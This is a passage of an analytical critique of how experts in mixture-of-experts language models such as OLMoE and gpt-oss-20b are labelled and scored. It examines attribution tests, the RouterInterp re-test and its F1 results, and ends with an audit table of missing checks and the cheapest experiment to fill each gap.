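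They measured how much each expert in the layer contributed directly to the target's score. If v is what the expert adds to the running state and u is the target word's column in the output matrix, the contribution is approximately

A = LN(v) · u,

where LN is a linear approximation of the model's final rescaling step. They then ranked the experts in the layer by this contribution.

In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or elsewhere in the top eight. OLMoE runs only eight experts on each token, so a top-eight rank shows little more than that the router chose the expert. Herbst and colleagues' chart groups the results into rank 1, ranks 2–3, ranks 4–8 and "not routed". Being chosen is still a success for the label, since a random expert would be chosen only 12.5% of the time.

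As a control, they tested the same experts on sentences written for other experts in the layer. The router left the expert out in 80% of these cases, which they describe as almost never choosing it. But random routing would leave it out in 87.5%, so the router chose these experts slightly more often than average. The control still shows that the labels distinguish between experts, because the router chose each expert much more often on sentences written for it.

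The test starts from the label, so it can't reveal activity that the label omits. The targets are also not entirely independent evidence, because the explainer's input included the tokens the expert promoted, and promotion was calculated in nearly the same way as the contributions in this test.

Expert 60 in layer 9 shows how a wrong label could pass the test. Its label, about proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, scored 0.88. In a case study, Herbst and colleagues conclude that the expert instead detects fragments of words, such as "iy", "az" and "awa", which are common in such names. The printed test sentences mention Tokyo, Dhaka and Narendra Modi, so the expert might succeed on them under either explanation. A better test would include English words that contain the fragments and non-Western names that don't.

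Herbst and colleagues conclude that their approach captures "the true causal mechanics of the model", which goes too far. Attribution calculates an expert's direct contribution without changing anything in the model. Eleven more layers follow an expert in layer 4, and they could strengthen or cancel its contribution. To confirm an effect, a researcher would have to ablate the expert, for example by setting its output to zero on the trigger, and measure how much the target's probability falls. It should fall more than it does when the researcher ablates another expert that is equally active on that token. The paper's impact statement recommends ablations.

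### RouterInterp's re-test

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, October 2026) tests Herbst and colleagues' method against a new one, also called RouterInterp, whose labels are designed to explain when the router selects an expert. The new method picks the 45 SAE features with the largest estimated effect on that selection. For each feature, the explainer gets windows where the feature fires, some in which the router selects the expert and some in which it doesn't. The explainer can describe as many separate patterns as it finds.

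They used both methods to write new labels for gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, keeping the original prompt for Herbst and colleagues' method. Claude Sonnet 5 was the explainer and GPT-5.6 Luna was the scorer. Each test had 15 positive windows, with at least one token routed to the expert, and 85 negative windows, with none. The negative windows were marked at random, with the number of marks per window drawn from the same distribution as in the positive windows, so the scorer couldn't tell the two apart by counting marks. The table gives average F1.

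| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |
| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| list of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens, without a label | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| always "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

On OLMoE, Herbst and colleagues' method did worse than a simple list of tokens. Its labels for 19% of the experts were so narrow that they scored zero.

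These numbers don't refute the published scores of 0.8 and above, as Lasy and colleagues acknowledge. The re-test has far more negative windows, so a scorer that accepts every positive window and half of the negative ones would get 0.80 on the original test but only 0.41 on the re-test. The re-test also used a stricter scorer and tested a different claim. Herbst and colleagues' method describes where an expert has its largest effect, while the re-test covers every token that the router sends to the expert. The re-test therefore shows that such labels are a poor guide to routing, but they may still describe the expert's strongest activity correctly.

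The comparison between methods also depends on the share of positive windows. On gpt-oss-20b, RouterInterp averaged 0.47 precision and 0.64 recall. A simpler method, which gave the explainer ordinary routed windows instead of windows grouped by feature, averaged 0.30 precision and 0.81 recall. A rough conversion of these averages to a test with equal numbers of positive and negative windows gives an F1 of 0.72 for RouterInterp and 0.76 for the simpler method, which would reverse their order. Lasy and colleagues made 15% of the test windows positive because each expert receives close to that share of tokens. But if routing were independent from token to token, about 99% of 32-token windows would contain at least one token routed to any given expert. Neither test measures how often a label would be right on ordinary text.

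Lasy and colleagues also looked for evidence that experts have several roles. They sorted the features' labels into about 50 groups by meaning and counted how many groups each expert's 20 most predictive features fell into. The average was 10.8 for the last layer of OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for random features. This makes it look unlikely that an expert has a single role that 3 to 12 words could describe. It doesn't prove that the roles are unrelated, because an expert devoted to one broad subject could cover several of the 50 groups. The result needn't conflict with the Java expert, because the router may send an expert many kinds of token while the expert has a strong effect on only a few.

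### The completed audit

The shuffled-label control should come first, because it needs only one more scorer call per expert, and a high score with shuffled labels would make the other scores meaningless. The known-answer test takes only slightly more compute. It combines the top windows of two experts with clearly different labels into an artificial expert with two roles, and a correct label has to mention both.

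| Check | Result | Cheapest experiment to fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Units chosen without a hypothesis | passed | none needed |
| Neutral prompt for the explainer | failed: asks for one "computational role" | relabel 100 experts from the same windows, allowing several patterns or none |
| Scorer sees only the label and test windows | passed | none needed |
| Scorer differs from explainer | failed: Gemini 3 Flash did both | rescore the published labels with another company's model |
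| Separate explanation and test examples | passed | search for near-duplicates between the sets |
| Test covers the whole range of activity | failed: top 40 windows only | score the same labels on windows with medium and low activity |
| Random and close negative examples | failed: only other experts' top windows | add random windows, and top windows from experts with similar labels |
| Shuffled labels and explanation-free rules | not reported | swap labels within each layer; score a rule based on the number of marks |
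| Units with known answers | not reported | label artificial experts made from the windows of two real ones |
| Repeated draws | not reported | redraw the split of the 40 windows five times, then relabel and rescore |
| Specialisation without labels | passed for narrowness, not for a single role | count how many unrelated groups each expert's promoted tokens form |
| New inputs written from the label | passed in part: 30 experts, with a control | add near misses, such as English words with the fragments that activate expert 60 |
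| Effect of an intervention | not reported: attribution only | ablate each expert on its 20 published test cases |
| Blind human review of high-scoring labels | not reported | have two people judge 100 random labels that scored above 0.8 |
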